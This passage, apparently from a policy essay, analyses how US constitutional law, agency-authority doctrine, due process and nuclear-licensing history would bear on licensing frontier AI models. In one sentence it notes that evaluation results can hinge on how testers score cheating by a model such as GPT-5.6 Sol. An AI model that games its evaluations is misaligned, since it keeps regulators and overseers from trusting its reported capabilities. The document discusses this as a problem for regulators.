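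Courts would probably protect training code as speech, because engineers write and discuss it. They probably would not protect weights, which are instructions to a machine that nobody reads. They would probably protect the text a model produces, but as the speech of the person using the model rather than of the model itself.

The best-known precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed a licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of appeals judges held that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained his source code, the version that programmers read. Mark and Scher compare a model's weights to object code, the version a computer runs, and read the case as denying object code constitutional protection, but the judges left that question open. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

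In 2001, another appeals court decided a case closer to that of open weights. It upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for decrypting DVDs. The judges accepted that the code was partly speech but held that the law targeted what the program did. A government could defend a ban on publishing dangerous weights in the same way, by arguing that it was preventing break-ins, whatever ideas the file might also convey.

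That defence is weaker for rules about a model's answers. A rule against releasing a model that can write instructions for making a virus depends on the content of what the model writes. Courts uphold content-based rules only if they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could meet this standard for biological weapons. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without proof that an attack was imminent. They expect some judges to find the risk of losing control of AI too speculative. Courts would almost certainly strike down a test like China's, which grades a model's political answers.

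A licence to train restricts a company before there is any output to protect, so it may look more like a rule about equipment than a restriction on speech. But a developer could cite the Supreme Court's 1983 decision to strike down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, and argue that chips play the same role for a language model.

Mark and Scher list four safeguards that a licence needs if it restricts speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The fourth safeguard conflicts with high-hazard regulation, which puts the burden on the operator. A licensing law might still be upheld, because the Supreme Court does not demand the same safeguards for permits that do not depend on the content of speech, and in 1990 a group of justices would have dropped the government's burden in a case about licences for sex businesses.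 A cautious legislature could divide the burden anyway, requiring the developer to supply the safety evidence and the authority to defend any refusal before a judge.

The law could also require explicit approval and still provide for prompt decisions. Instead of treating silence as permission, it could set a deadline and let the company go to court if the regulator missed it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether weights or a model's answers are speech, so nobody can be sure how it would rule on these requirements.

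### How clearly Congress must speak

An agency can license models only if Congress gives it the power. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a federal plan to move electricity generation away from coal, because Congress had not clearly authorized such an important decision. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could impose a general licence on AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology sets voluntary standards. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to make developers report large training runs, exists to secure supplies for national defence, which is nearly the opposite of restricting a model's release.

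The new law would therefore have to name the steps that need permission, such as training, internal use and publication of the weights, but it would not have to list every test. The Atomic Energy Act tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to protect public health and safety and leaves most of the detail to the commission. In 1968 an appeals court called the regulator's freedom under the act almost unique. Judges today might read such a broad grant of power more narrowly, but they would have little reason to doubt that Congress meant to require licences for reactors.

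Writing the detailed rules takes time. According to Mark and Scher, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a major proposal, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90 days. Together these steps can take up to about eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule or answer the comments. At the rate Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would more than triple in that time.

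Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the AI authority from these steps. This would be faster, but public comment lets outsiders catch a regulator's mistakes. Congress could instead put the lasting duties in regulations and let the authority publish its current tests as guidance, as the nuclear regulator does with its numbers for "highly unlikely" accidents.

Courts can also overturn a decision if the agency fails to explain how the evidence supports it. This would be important for AI because a test result can depend on how the testers score cheating, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. An authority that refused a licence based on the highest of several estimates would have to give a good reason for using that estimate.

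### What a refused applicant could demand

The Constitution forbids the government to take away property without due process of law, but a company can invoke this protection for a licence only if it is already entitled to it. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that a professor whose one-year contract had ended had no right to a hearing, since nothing entitled him to another year. By the same reasoning, a developer refused its first licence has a weaker claim than one whose licence the authority revokes. Mark and Scher warn that a company could still claim it had reason to expect a licence after spending heavily on a model. They recommend that the law state when an entitlement begins, and that licences expire unless renewed.

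The government must usually hold a hearing before it revokes a licence. The Supreme Court decided in 1971 that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he might be at fault. Courts decide how much procedure is due by weighing the company's interest, the chance that more procedure would prevent a mistake, and the government's interest in acting quickly. In an emergency, the hearing can come later. In 1908 the Court let Chicago seize supposedly rotten food from a cold store before giving the owner a hearing. A licensing authority could probably stop a dangerous model before a hearing too.

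Secret evidence is a harder problem, particularly if the NSA does the testing. A 2014 appeals court ruling gives some guidance. President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon, and the court held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. A developer could expect at least that much. It might still lose because of a classified test it never saw, and an honest mistake in that test would be hard to find.

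A company might also demand compensation for the money it spent on a model it could not release. Mark and Scher leave that question aside. The claim would be weaker if the law already required permission when the company began spending.

### From 1946 to 1974

Congress took 28 years to create the kind of nuclear licensing authority the United States has now. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control of nuclear technology to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and kept private companies from owning reactors. A second Act in 1954 let companies build and run reactors under licence.

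AI developers have more reason to resist licensing than companies did in 1954, because a licence would take away a freedom they already use, whereas the 1954 law gave companies a new one. The politics of 1946 were also simpler because Congress gave nearly all atomic legislation to one joint committee. The pending AI bills are spread among committees for commerce, intelligence and homeland security.

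The Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and the two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 its safety advisers reported that they lacked the information to be sure a planned experimental reactor could run safely near Detroit. The commission issued a construction permit anyway. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring public hearings and publication of the advisers' reports. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit because the commission still had to make a final safety finding before the reactor could run. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

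In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave its licensing work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has no duty to promote the industry. The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act would each put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, whose general mission is to promote American business. That may be the quickest way to set one up, but it would recreate the conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it, which Congress took twenty years to remove from nuclear licensing.
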